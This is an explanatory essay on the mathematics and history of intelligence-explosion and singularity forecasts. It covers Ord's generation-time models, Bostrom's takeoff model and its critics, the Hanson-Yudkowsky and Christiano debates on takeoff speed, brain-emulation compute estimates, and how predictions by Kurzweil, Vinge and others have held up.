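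If research effort R stays the same, growth in capability A slows as A rises. To keep growth steady, R^λ has to rise in proportion to A^β, so A rises in proportion to R^(λ/β). The ratio r = λ/β is therefore the number of times capability doubles when research effort doubles.

Now let AI do the research on a fixed stock of computers, and let A measure how efficiently it uses them. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many artificial researchers, so R is proportional to A. Putting A in place of R gives:

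growth rate of A ∝ A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is greater than 1. The next table covers three values of β, with λ set to 0.6 and the first doubling assumed to take a year.

| β | r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Tenth doubling | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 10.4 months | 9.1 months | 3.4 months | Infinite after 7.7 years |
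| 0.6 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | Steady exponential growth |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 13.8 months | 15.8 months | 42 months | Ever slower growth |

A modest difference in how quickly new ideas get harder to find separates a singularity from a slowdown, so forecasts depend heavily on estimates of r, which a later section examines. Even if r is above 1, the first few doublings don't look dramatic.

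Toby Ord of Oxford University, who sets out this derivation in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that it isn't really a model of an intelligence explosion. A measures efficiency, so the result is an explosion in the amount of AI labour. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point as λ/β.)

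### Generation time

Engineers have to design, train and test a new AI system before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time. He compares the process to the howl of feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, too short for most listeners to notice. The steps in AI research can last months or years. The standard model treats progress as continuous, as though every tiny gain in capability immediately helped to produce the next, and Ord shows that including the steps changes the mathematics.

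Suppose capability starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own square. If growth is continuous, capability reaches infinity after one unit of time. If capability instead grows in generations, each taking one unit of time and adding the square of current capability, the sequence runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442. This sequence has only reached 2 when the continuous curve reaches infinity. It then grows faster than any exponential, but it is still finite at any given date, because only a finite number of generations have passed and each has added a finite amount.

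In the standard model, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord calls such growth "singular". The model therefore misses growth that is faster than exponential but not singular. Such growth is possible even in continuous models, though only in a narrow range of cases. If A grows at a rate proportional to A × log A, for example, it rises as an exponential of an exponential and has no vertical asymptote. This could happen if each AI researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers. If each step takes at least some minimum time, all growth faster than exponential is of this kind.

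Ord proves that unlimited gains produce singular growth only if infinitely many generations fit into a finite time. The generation time can fall towards zero without meeting this condition. If generations take 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, more than 12,000 fit into the first ten years, but the total time still grows without limit, so there is no singularity, however large the gain in each. If they take 1 year, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, infinitely many fit into two years, and even a small fixed gain per generation adds up to infinity. Singular growth therefore depends much more on shortening the generations than on enlarging the gains.

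This condition still holds when ideas arrive at random. In the model of *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), they arrive at a rate proportional to some power of current capability. If that power is above zero, the average waits between ideas shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, so capability is certain to reach infinity at a finite date. Otherwise it never does. The same theorem rules out a singularity if there is a limit on how fast ideas can arrive, and the paper calls the singularity "a property of the idealised power law".

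Some limit on how short a generation can be seems unavoidable, since laboratories must train each new model and factories must make each new chip. The four-year series shows how much difference this limit makes. If the generations shorten as before, from 24 months to 12, 6, 3 and 1.5, but none can take less than a month, speed still doubles in each generation.

| Months from the start | Speed without a floor | Speed with a one-month floor |
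|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 2 |
| 36 | 4 | 4 |
| 42 | 8 | 8 |
| 45 | 16 | 16 |
| 46.5 | 32 | 32 |
| 48 | Infinite | 64 |
| 54 | – | 4,096 |
| 60 | – | 262,144 |

The two histories are identical for almost four years. Then the one without a floor reaches infinity, while the one with a floor settles into exponential growth, doubling every month. The floor prevents a singularity in the mathematical sense, but that would hardly reassure people living through a 4,096-fold increase every year.

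Ord expects something like the right-hand column. He describes an explosion that begins at the pace of human research, speeds up as AI takes over the work, becomes a much faster exponential once the time between generations can't get any shorter, and levels off as the machines approach some ceiling. The steepness of the fast phase would depend on which feedback loop the AI uses. In Ord's examples, one cycle takes decades if it requires a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology, months if it requires better training of a model, and seconds if it only improves the software scaffold around a model. He suspects that the fastest loops would soon stop producing gains if nothing else changed.

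Observers couldn't easily tell from the early data which kind of growth they were watching. If AI improved by 10 per cent one month, 20 the next and 30 the month after, they might expect a vertical asymptote, but that pattern can continue for ever without one. Growth could also be dangerous without taking an exotic form. Ord notes that if AI simply made research ten times as fast, there would be a decade of progress every year.

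### Bostrom's fast, moderate and slow takeoffs

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used a more general model in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the rate at which a machine's intelligence increases equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the design effort, weighted by quality, that goes into improving the machine. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence.

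Bostrom called the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence a takeoff. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, and a moderate one lasts months or years. A slow one lasts decades or centuries, according to a summary by the blog Productivity Readers (2020). He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but didn't exclude a slow one. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, much of his case depends on a "crossover" point at which the AI supplies much of the effort to improve it. After that, every gain in its intelligence also increases the effort going into further improvement.

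In his best-known example, recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so a machine twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve by one unit. Thorstad reports that intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, rises a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

These figures follow from two further assumptions. The first is that a constant human effort, c, would by itself double the machine's intelligence, I, every 18 months. The second is that the machine's own effort equals c at the start and rises in proportion to I. On a suitable scale, the rate of increase is then (c + I) × I. The time to the first doubling is 18 × log₂(4/3), or 7.5 months, and the time to infinity is 18 × log₂ 2, or 18 months. Intelligence reaches a thousand times its starting level at 17.97 months, so the remaining growth to infinity would take about 19 hours. That remaining growth could not happen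 if the generation time were even one month.

Bostrom based his assumption of falling recalcitrance on history. If roughly constant effort had doubled the capacity of computers every 18 months, a rate consistent with Moore's law and better software, then each further unit must have become easier to add. Thorstad objects that growth in capacity overstates growth in intelligence, and that the effort wasn't constant. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-millionfold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Economists estimate that doubling the number of transistors took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, which under Bostrom's own model wouldn't support even exponential growth.

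The rise in effort weakens Bostrom's argument less than Thorstad supposes, because recalcitrance is the effort needed for each added unit of intelligence, not for each doubling. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-millionfold from 1971 to 2014. A doubling in 2014 therefore added about three million times as many transistors as one in 1971 and took 18 times the effort, so the effort per added transistor fell more than 150,000-fold. If transistor count measured intelligence, that fall would still be enough for hyperbolic growth in Bostrom's model.

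Thorstad has a much stronger case when he denies that they are. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence has risen by equal steps while the effort behind each step has multiplied, recalcitrance has gone up. But this too depends on the scale. Chess ratings are essentially logarithms of playing strength, as Ord points out, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of winning.

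A true singularity depends less on the choice of measure, because if a score reaches infinity, so does its logarithm. But an infinite score can be harmless. For example, the average time between a system's mistakes goes to infinity when its accuracy merely reaches 100 per cent.

Bostrom had other reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. A machine that had just reached human level might improve quickly by reading a whole library or running on more computers, or a programmer might find the one missing insight. Thorstad finds the first two plausible but sees no reason why they should lead all the way to superintelligence, and he considers the third a hope without evidence. A member of the reading group added that unused text and hardware provide only a one-time gain, and that developers had probably used them already. A one-time gain could produce a jump, but not the sustained acceleration in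 Bostrom's example.

### One project or the whole economy?

Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed their argument in 2008 in a long debate on the blog Overcoming Bias. By then they disagreed mainly about where an explosion would take place. Yudkowsky thought that a single project, perhaps a small one, could build an AI that improved itself too quickly for the rest of the world to catch up. He argued largely from human evolution. Human brains are only about three times the size of chimpanzees' and have much the same basic design, yet only people build cities. And natural selection never used those better brains to design better brains, as a self-improving AI would.

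Hanson also expected growth to speed up enormously, possibly until the world economy doubled in weeks or months, but he thought the whole economy would speed up together. Farming and industry had each raised the world's growth rate many times over without any one tribe or company taking control of everything. Innovators leak ideas to their rivals and sell them tools, and Hanson believed a capable AI would need a vast stock of separate pieces of knowledge, more than any one team could produce. An earlier discussion of Vinge's essay, hosted on Hanson's website, includes the related objection that progress sped up greatly over the last hundred thousand years although brains ran no faster. If trade and accumulated knowledge can do that, acceleration does not require a change in the design of one mind.

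The speed of growth affects who is right, because the same head start gives a larger advantage when growth is faster. If capability doubles every 18 months, a project that is six months ahead of its rival is 1.26 times as capable. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the project 64 times as capable. A fast takeoff could therefore let one of several nearly equal projects pull far ahead, unless its rivals could copy its discoveries within weeks.

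Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took a position closer to Hanson's in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at improving AI, someone will build one that is slightly worse at it, which people will already be using to speed up research and make money. He thought that many developers competing to find profitable improvements would be unlikely to overlook one that suddenly changed everything. In reply to the argument from evolution, he pointed out that natural selection didn't favour animals for their ability to build a civilisation, so that ability could appear suddenly, whereas AI developers look for useful abilities from the start.

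Christiano proposed a test based on the world's total output. In what he called a slow takeoff, output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In a fast takeoff, the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. Even his slow takeoff is very fast by ordinary standards, since doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. He claimed only that the curve would be continuous. If he is right, governments would see the economy transformed before superintelligence arrived, but they might have only a few years to respond.

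## Does it matter how hard the brain is to simulate?

An intelligence explosion needs a machine that can do research about as well as people can. The most direct argument that such a machine is possible is that human brains already have this ability and engineers could copy one. Critics answer that the brain is vastly more complicated than enthusiasts suppose. Believers in the singularity give two reasons why this hardly matters. One is that computing power grows exponentially, so even a huge underestimate of the brain's complexity would delay the copy by only a few decades. The other is that copying a brain is just one way to build an intelligent machine.

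### The emulation argument

A whole brain emulation simulates a particular brain in enough detail to reproduce its approximate behaviour. Chalmers argues that the human brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it before long, and that if they do, there will be AI.

By "machine" Chalmers means a complex system whose parts interact according to laws, which seems to be true of every other organ. For the second step, he points out that a computer can in principle simulate physics as closely as anyone likes, and a brain is made of physical particles. This shows that emulation is possible, but simulating every particle would take an impractical amount of computation. His case for "before long" therefore depends on his other reason, that scientists keep getting better at simulating biological machines and have met no obvious limit. The last step is almost true by definition, since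 an emulation behaves roughly as the person would and Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour.

Several philosophers have rejected parts of the argument. J. R. Lucas argued that people can outdo any machine because of Gödel's theorem, by which any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Penrose likewise holds that no ordinary computer can emulate human thought. Hubert Dreyfus denied that thinking consists of applying rules to symbols. Chalmers replies that an artificial mind need not be a conventional computer program. Like Vinge, he sees no reason why engineers couldn't exploit the quantum effects that Penrose attributes to neurons, and he notes that Dreyfus's objection doesn't rule out networks of simple units that follow no explicit rules. The most capable AI systems today are networks of that kind, which supports Dreyfus's view.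 Penrose's view matters more for the timetable, because if he is right, no amount of ordinary computing power is enough, and engineers would have to invent a new kind of machine first.

John Searle objected that a computer could behave intelligently without understanding anything. He imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without knowing a word of the language. Chalmers thinks Searle is wrong, but his argument doesn't depend on that, because a machine that designs better machines without understanding them would still set off an intelligence explosion.

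The remaining possibility is that something non-physical affects what the brain does and no machine can reproduce it. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism, the view that the mind is not wholly physical, but sees little evidence for this strong form. He doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled.

### How much would an underestimate cost?

If the brain needs D times as much computing power as forecasters thought, and the computing power a dollar buys doubles every T years, then engineers have to wait log₂(D) more doublings, or T × log₂(D) years. A thousandfold error adds about ten doublings, and a millionfold error adds only about twenty.

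Kurzweil used this reasoning when the critic Edward Rothstein suggested that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than Kurzweil thought. He replied, in an exchange recorded in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), that an error by a factor of a thousand would mean a delay of nine years, a factor of a million 17 years, and a factor of a billion 26 years. These figures imply that computing power doubles every ten or eleven months. The table gives the delay for that rate and for two slower ones.

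| Underestimate (D) | Doublings needed | Delay if doubling takes 10.5 months | Delay if it takes 2 years | Delay if it takes 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 10 | 9 years | 20 years | 40 years |
| A million | 20 | 17 years | 40 years | 80 years |
| A billion | 30 | 26 years | 60 years | 120 years |
| Ten billion | 33 | 29 years | 66 years | 133 years |

The arithmetic is right, and it explains why believers in the singularity aren't much troubled by findings that neurons are more complicated than previously thought. But a 66-year delay would matter a great deal to someone who claims that the singularity is near. The argument also requires the trend to continue for another 33 doublings, which is a strong assumption.

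The formula also assumes that hardware is the obstacle. The roboticist Winfield, in *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, compares computing power to the marble for a cathedral. Builders may need 150,000 tons of it, but they also need a design and the skill to carry it out. Kurzweil, quoted by AI Impacts, likewise called hardware "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the software to come from studying the brain, because the resolution of scanners was doubling every year and working models soon followed the data. AI Impacts points out that he never expressed this progress in the same units as hardware progress, so nobody can tell whether the software and hardware would arrive together. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that software was the biggest bottleneck and that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms.

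Even Vinge conceded that the difficulty of simulating the brain might matter. His scenario without a singularity assumes that computers were ten billion times less powerful than the brain, as a minority suspected at a workshop in August 1992. Most participants thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, and another minority believed the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand of it.

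Yet the formula gives a date even for a ten-billion-fold shortfall. At one doubling every two years, computers would catch up in about 2058. Vinge reached a different answer because he thought that progress in chips would eventually require machines to take over the design work. If machines were still too far from human ability by then, neither they nor people could continue the work, and computers would stop improving before the shortfall was made up. Vinge expected this levelling-off to show in the early 2000s, but computers kept improving for many years afterwards. Still, his scenario is a reason to doubt the delay formula's assumption that T and D are independent.

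### How much computing does the brain do?

The roboticist Hans Moravec based his estimate on the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understand it well and robots do something similar. According to Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, the calculation goes as follows:

- The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second.
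- A robot's vision program takes about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second.
- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) instructions a second.

The last step assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina, and that programmers could imitate it as efficiently. Moravec's estimate is for efficient programs that do the same job as groups of a thousand neurons, not for a simulation of the brain. It works out to a thousand instructions a second for each neuron, which he said was probably too few to simulate a real one, because a neuron can fire a thousand precisely timed pulses in that second.

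Moravec's figure had also risen. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled getting 10¹² in the early 1970s by counting switching operations, 10¹³ in the mid-1980s by scaling up from the retina by number of neurons, and 10¹⁴ in the 1990s by scaling up by volume instead. His forecasts from the 1970s, of ten and then twenty years, assumed a huge, well-funded project that never came. The last tenfold increase barely changed his date, as the delay argument would suggest. In the 1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to reach his target by 2020 or 2030. After the final revision he expected a $1,000 computer to reach the new target by about 2030, because the cost of computing had fallen faster than he had assumed.

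An emulation needs far more computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, estimated that simulating the brain as a network of neurons that send one another pulses would take about 10¹⁸ operations a second, while simulating the electrical activity within each neuron would take about 10²². If Moore's law continued, they expected sufficient hardware for the simpler version in 2019 and for the more detailed one in 2033. A ten-thousandfold increase in the computing needed moved the date by only fourteen years. The IEET, a think tank that Bostrom had co-founded, described emulation in its announcement *Whole Brain Emulation Roadmap Now Available from FHI* (2008) as a formidable problem that "extrapolations of current technology" could apparently solve.

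The most thorough estimate is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. One counts the operations needed to model the brain's mechanisms, and another, which Moravec used, scales up from a part of the brain whose function computers can match. The other two start from the brain's energy supply and from how much information its parts can exchange. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at less than 10 per cent. Those two figures differ by a factor of a million, and computing power that doubled every two years would take about 40 years to grow that much.

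Other writers suspected that the common estimates relied on outdated biology. Dettmers (2015), a deep learning researcher, complained that Kurzweil was still using the neuroscience of 2005. He estimated that people in 2005 knew less than 0.1% of what they knew about the brain ten years later, though he admitted that this number was "a bit off".

Engineers have now built machines at several of these levels. A single high-end AI chip of the early 2020s could do about 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, and in 2022 the American supercomputer Frontier, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars, passed 10¹⁸. If hardware were the only obstacle, someone could already have run a simple emulation of a human brain, slowly if necessary.

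### Can anyone copy a brain without understanding it?

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves predicted in 2011 that software would be the obstacle to a singularity. They wrote that running today's software faster won't produce one, and that better software requires a scientific understanding of human cognition. Researchers, they said, were "just scraping the surface" of that. They also expected a "complexity brake", meaning that the more scientists learn about the brain, the more complicated the next layer turns out to be. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reproduces parts of their article and of Kurzweil's reply.

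In AI Impacts' reconstruction of the argument, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain, duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought progress on all three was too slow to succeed by 2045. They argued that even duplication would require understanding the brain, though it looks like a way to avoid that. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their analogy that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not enable a programmer to simulate its flight, because the programmer would also have to know how the parts work together.

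Kurzweil replied that an overall trend can be predictable even when individual discoveries aren't. The laws of thermodynamics describe a gas very precisely, although no one can predict where a given molecule will go. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, they found another technology and computing went on improving. This is a reasonable defence of a trend in hardware, but it doesn't help with software unless progress in understanding the brain follows a similar trend. AI Impacts notes that Allen gave no measurements of that progress either.

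Kurzweil also argued that the brain can't be as complicated as Allen believed, because its design must fit in the genome. *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (Kurzweil, 2006) puts this design information at 30 to 100 million bytes after compression. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, so most of its structure must consist of repeated patterns.

The biologist PZ Myers had already attacked this argument in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain* (2010). He compared it to counting the transistors in an Intel chip and concluding that every operating system and computer game must be simple. The genome starts a process of development, and later events keep adding information. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) points out that Kurzweil and Myers agreed that no one could reverse-engineer the brain from the genome alone, and that researchers have to examine the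 brain itself.

Myers has the stronger argument about emulation, because an emulation has to copy an adult brain, including the changes that decades of experience have made to its connections. Moravec allowed one byte for each connection, or 100 trillion bytes in total, which is about two million times the size of a 50-million-byte genome. Kurzweil conceded that experience adds a great deal of information, but he noted that AI systems can learn from experience too. His argument is therefore a better reason to build a fairly simple system that learns than to copy a brain. He told Allen that he wanted to find out how the brain's parts process information so that engineers could use the same methods, and that he wasn't proposing to simulate a whole brain from the bottom up.

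Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, argued that if scanners keep improving exponentially, engineers will be able to model human brains this century whether or not anyone understands them. He made an exception if experts have underestimated the brain's complexity by many orders of magnitude, so he accepted that the difficulty matters. Allen had objected that a scan must record how the brain works over time as well as its structure. Cannon pointed to progress in functional magnetic resonance imaging, but this method tracks blood flow in blocks of tissue that usually contain hundreds of thousands of neurons, which is much too coarse for copying a mind.

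The roundworm *C. elegans* is a good test of whether copying a brain requires understanding it. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. The map doesn't record how strongly each connection acts, and the models reproduce some of the worm's movements but not everything it does. Winfield, writing some time after 2016, is therefore generous in calling it the only complex organism for which anyone has demonstrated a whole brain emulation. After decades with a nearly complete diagram, researchers were still working out how the parts function together, as Allen and Greaves would have expected.

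Later work on the fruit fly is more encouraging for Cannon. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Another team gave every neuron the same simple equations, connected them according to the map, and predicted which ones would make the fly extend its mouthparts when it tasted sugar. Laboratory experiments confirmed most of the predictions. So researchers can learn a good deal about behaviour from a map of the connections, even when their model of each neuron is crude. But the model covered only a few reflexes, not learning, and a human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons.

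Maps of mammal brains cover much smaller fractions. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, which contains about 200,000 cells and half a billion connections. A human brain has about 1.5 million times that volume.

Simulations now cover far more neurons than maps of the brain's wiring do. A team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in 2024 that it had simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a person has, on about 14,000 graphics chips. The team inferred the wiring from brain scans, without a map of individual connections. Its model reproduced the patterns seen in scans of a resting brain and responded to a simple visual task, but it couldn't hold a conversation. Late in 2025 a Japanese and American group used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate the whole cortex of a mouse, about nine million neurons, in far more detail.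 That group also filled in the wiring from statistics.

These results undermine the delay formula as an argument about emulation. The Fudan team had enough computing power for a network of human size, but it didn't know the brain's actual connections or what each one does, and another ten doublings of computing power would not supply that information.

### Evolution and other routes

If emulation takes centuries, some other method may still work. Chalmers argues that natural selection produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster.

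The argument shows that nobody needs to understand intelligence to create it. It is a weaker guide to how long this would take, because evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck, as Chalmers acknowledges. We can't tell from its success on Earth how much luck it needed, because even if only one planet in a trillion produced intelligent life, anyone asking the question would be living on such a planet.

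Winfield calculated how much energy artificial evolution would use. If simulating and testing one creature takes energy e, evolving it takes g × p × e, where g is the number of generations and p is the population size. He estimated that a simulated robot with a nervous system like a roundworm's uses about 9 joules an hour, some 2,000 times as much as a real worm. A creature with as many connections as a human brain would need 10¹⁰ to 10¹² times more, and longer tests. Winfield estimated that simulating and testing one such creature would take about 0.1 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules). He multiplied this by a million, a factor he called very optimistic, to cover the generations, the populations, other species that evolve alongside, and failed attempts. The total is 100,000 exajoules, which would meet the world's energy needs for nearly 200 years at the 2010 rate of about 539 exajoules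 a year.

This is a strong objection to evolving a human-sized brain on the computers of his day, but the delay formula applies to energy as well. If the energy computers use per operation halves every two years, the energy needed falls to a single year's supply after about 15 years and to one per cent of a year's supply after 28. Winfield also assumed that a machine needs about as many connections as a human brain to be as capable, which he called "almost certainly not a safe assumption". Engineers also needn't copy evolution's wastefulness, because they can start from a design that already works and choose which variations to try.

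People could also try to enhance human brains with drugs, genetic engineering or implants, but Chalmers expects this to be a first stage at best.

Brain emulation alone doesn't lead beyond human level, but Chalmers thought it could still help. Researchers could run emulations faster than a living brain, have many work together, alter them to see what improves them, or study them to learn how thinking works. But the increase in intelligence would have to come from something other than better copying. So the difficulty of simulating the brain matters mainly for his first premise, that there will be AI, and hardly at all for whether AI would lead to superintelligence.

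The confidence we should place in Vinge's four routes depends on whether they would fail together. If each had an independent 30 per cent chance of success, there would be a 76 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. But three of them need better computers, so all three would be set back if hardware stopped improving. Artificial evolution, like emulation, may also depend on how hard the brain is to simulate. If the candidates have brain-like nervous systems and we have underestimated the computation a brain requires, every candidate will take more computation to test. Machine learning is less exposed, because a system can learn to do a task without doing it the way neurons do.

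### Language models

The most capable AI systems so far came from machine learning. To make a language model, engineers set up a network of simple units, loosely inspired by neurons, and have it predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. After each prediction, a program slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the right word more likely next time. Later training rewards useful answers. Engineers did not have to scan a brain or work out how people think to build systems that write working programs and solve difficult mathematical problems.

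Allen and Greaves were therefore wrong that advanced software requires a prior understanding of human cognition. Creating the software from scratch turned out to be the fastest of the three ways to get it. Kurzweil was right that the obstacles to understanding the brain would not hold AI back, but he expected much of the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, and little of it did.

The brain's computing power may still be a useful guide to how much hardware AI needs. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain does about 10²⁴ operations in its first 30 years. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used around 2 × 10²⁵, about twenty times as many, to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Someone who trusted Carlsmith's estimate might have expected roughly this. But the comparison depends on the estimate of the brain's speed. At 10²¹ operations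 a second, a brain would do 50,000 times as many operations in its first 30 years as GPT-4's training used.

Language models also learn very differently from people. They train on trillions of words, whereas a child learns to talk from millions. Much of the models' ability comes from text that people wrote, and Winfield argues that human intelligence depends on having a body and growing up in the world. If AI research requires some ability that brains acquire from little experience and language models can't acquire, engineers may have to learn more about the brain. They could look for such a gap by testing the models on AI research, which doesn't require simulating a brain.

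## When was it supposed to come, and how have the dates held up?

Predictions of human-level machines are nearly as old as AI research. According to Moravec, quoted in Open Philanthropy (2016), John McCarthy hoped to build a fully intelligent machine within ten years when he set up an AI project at Stanford in 1963. In 1993, Vinge acknowledged in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that enthusiasts had been promising AI within thirty years for the last thirty years. A forecast can't be proved wrong if its date keeps moving, so Vinge gave calendar dates. The table lists his forecast with other well-known ones.

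| Author | Year made | Prediction | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy | 1963 | A fully intelligent machine in about a decade | Wrong |
| Good | 1965 | More probably than not, an ultraintelligent machine before 2001 | Did not happen |
| Moravec | 1988 | Human-level AI around 2010 | Wrong |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence, between 2005 and 2030 | Right about 2005; four years left |
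| Yudkowsky | 1996 | A singularity by 2021 | Wrong; he had already disowned it |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI by 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | The singularity in 2045 | Open |
| Chalmers | 2010 | Surprised by human-level AI before 2040, but more likely than not before 2100 | Open, and sensitive to the definition |

Good and Chalmers set very different standards for machine intelligence. Good's machine had to surpass every person at every intellectual activity, and no machine does that today. Chalmers required only the level of an average human. Language models already score higher than most people on many written tests, though researchers disagree about whether they match an average person overall. Chalmers's forecast may therefore prove too cautious, even if Good's machine is never built.

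Yudkowsky got his date of 2021 by estimating the brain's raw processing power and when computers would match it. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky later marked the page "obsolete" and stopped endorsing either the date or the argument from hardware. In 2021 Yudkowsky published *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, which attacks this way of predicting when AI will arrive. In the paper's imaginary conversation with Moravec, Yudkowsky's character calls anything more than two or three years away "the unimaginably far future".

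Kurzweil repeated both of his dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). His 2029 forecast has an unusually clear test, because he has a $20,000 bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. A computer must sit a two-hour interview with each of three judges and persuade at least two of them that it is human. In 2025 researchers in San Diego reported that, in five-minute conversations, people took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. A two-hour interview gives a judge many more chances to find a weakness, so the result is encouraging for Kurzweil but does not settle the bet.

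### How Kurzweil gets to 2045

Kurzweil bases his dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which he set out in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), four years before his book. Under this law, each stage of evolution or technology provides the tools for the next, so the next comes sooner. For example, people used early computers to design better ones. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes the law as a claim that the singularity is "not just likely but inevitable".

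One piece of evidence is a chart of milestones, from the first life on Earth to the computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows how long the next one took to arrive. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the time by ten. The points lie close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present, so the wait after each milestone was roughly proportional to how long ago it happened.

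The chart doesn't yield the year 2045. That comes from extrapolating the price of computing, in three steps:

- A human brain does about 10¹⁶ operations a second, so ten billion brains do 10²⁶.
- By the mid-2040s, a thousand dollars will buy a computer that does 10²⁶ operations a second.
- If the world spends a trillion dollars a year on such computers, it will add 10³⁵ operations a second each year, a billion times as much as all human brains together.

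Kurzweil thought that machine intelligence a billion times greater than human intelligence would be enough for a profound break in history. But an exponential curve has no point at which a break must occur, and a different threshold would have produced a different year.

The extrapolation is already behind schedule. Kurzweil expected a thousand dollars to buy 10¹⁶ operations a second by around 2020. A graphics card at that price in the mid-2020s does between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵, depending on how precise the arithmetic has to be, which is ten to a hundred times less. If computing per dollar doubles every two years from the higher figure, a thousand dollars will buy 10²⁶ operations a second after 73 years, in about 2099. Kurzweil's date is more than half a century earlier because he expected the doublings to get faster.

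This doesn't rule out a singularity in 2045, because companies can spend more on computers and better software can get more intelligence out of each operation. But a forecaster who relies on either needs evidence for it beyond the trend in hardware prices.

### Chosen milestones and S-curves

Critics of the milestone chart suspect that it reflects how people remember history. Recent events are more familiar, so an author tends to list more of them. Suppose someone picks events from 100,000, 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps are 90,000, 9,000, 900 and 90 years, and they form a straight line on Kurzweil's chart. A monk in the year 1000 who picked events the same way would have drawn the same line, and might have concluded that history would reach its climax in his lifetime.

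Kurzweil answered the charge of picking events to fit his trend by combining fifteen lists from different sources, including *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. This reduces the influence of any one author's taste, but it doesn't help if all fifteen authors remember the recent past better than the distant past.

The writer Kevin Kelly made a related complaint in his essay *The Singularity Is Always Near*. From any point on an exponential curve, the steep part does appear to be just ahead. Kurzweil replied in 2006 that he was thinking of the event horizon around a black hole, where densities are finite but an outside observer has difficulty seeing further in, and that he had never meant a point of infinity. That is a good answer to the charge that he predicted infinite progress, but it makes the date harder to defend. How far ahead people can see is a matter of judgement,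 and there is no obvious reason for their view to end in 2045.

Theodore Modis, a physicist turned business forecaster, compiled some of the milestone data that Kurzweil used. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) recalled that he once thought he had discovered the subject himself, and that the BBC's *Horizon* programme found even his own work "too speculative". His main objection, from *There Will Be No Singularity* (Modis, 2011), is that every exponential in a real growth process is the early part of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off at a ceiling.

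An exponential fitted to the earliest growth of a logistic curve, the standard S-curve, is 1/(1 − p) times as high as the curve itself, where p is the fraction of the ceiling the curve has reached. At 1 per cent of the ceiling, the two differ by only 1 per cent, too little to detect in ordinary data. At 13 per cent the exponential is 15 per cent too high, and at 50 per cent it is double the real value.

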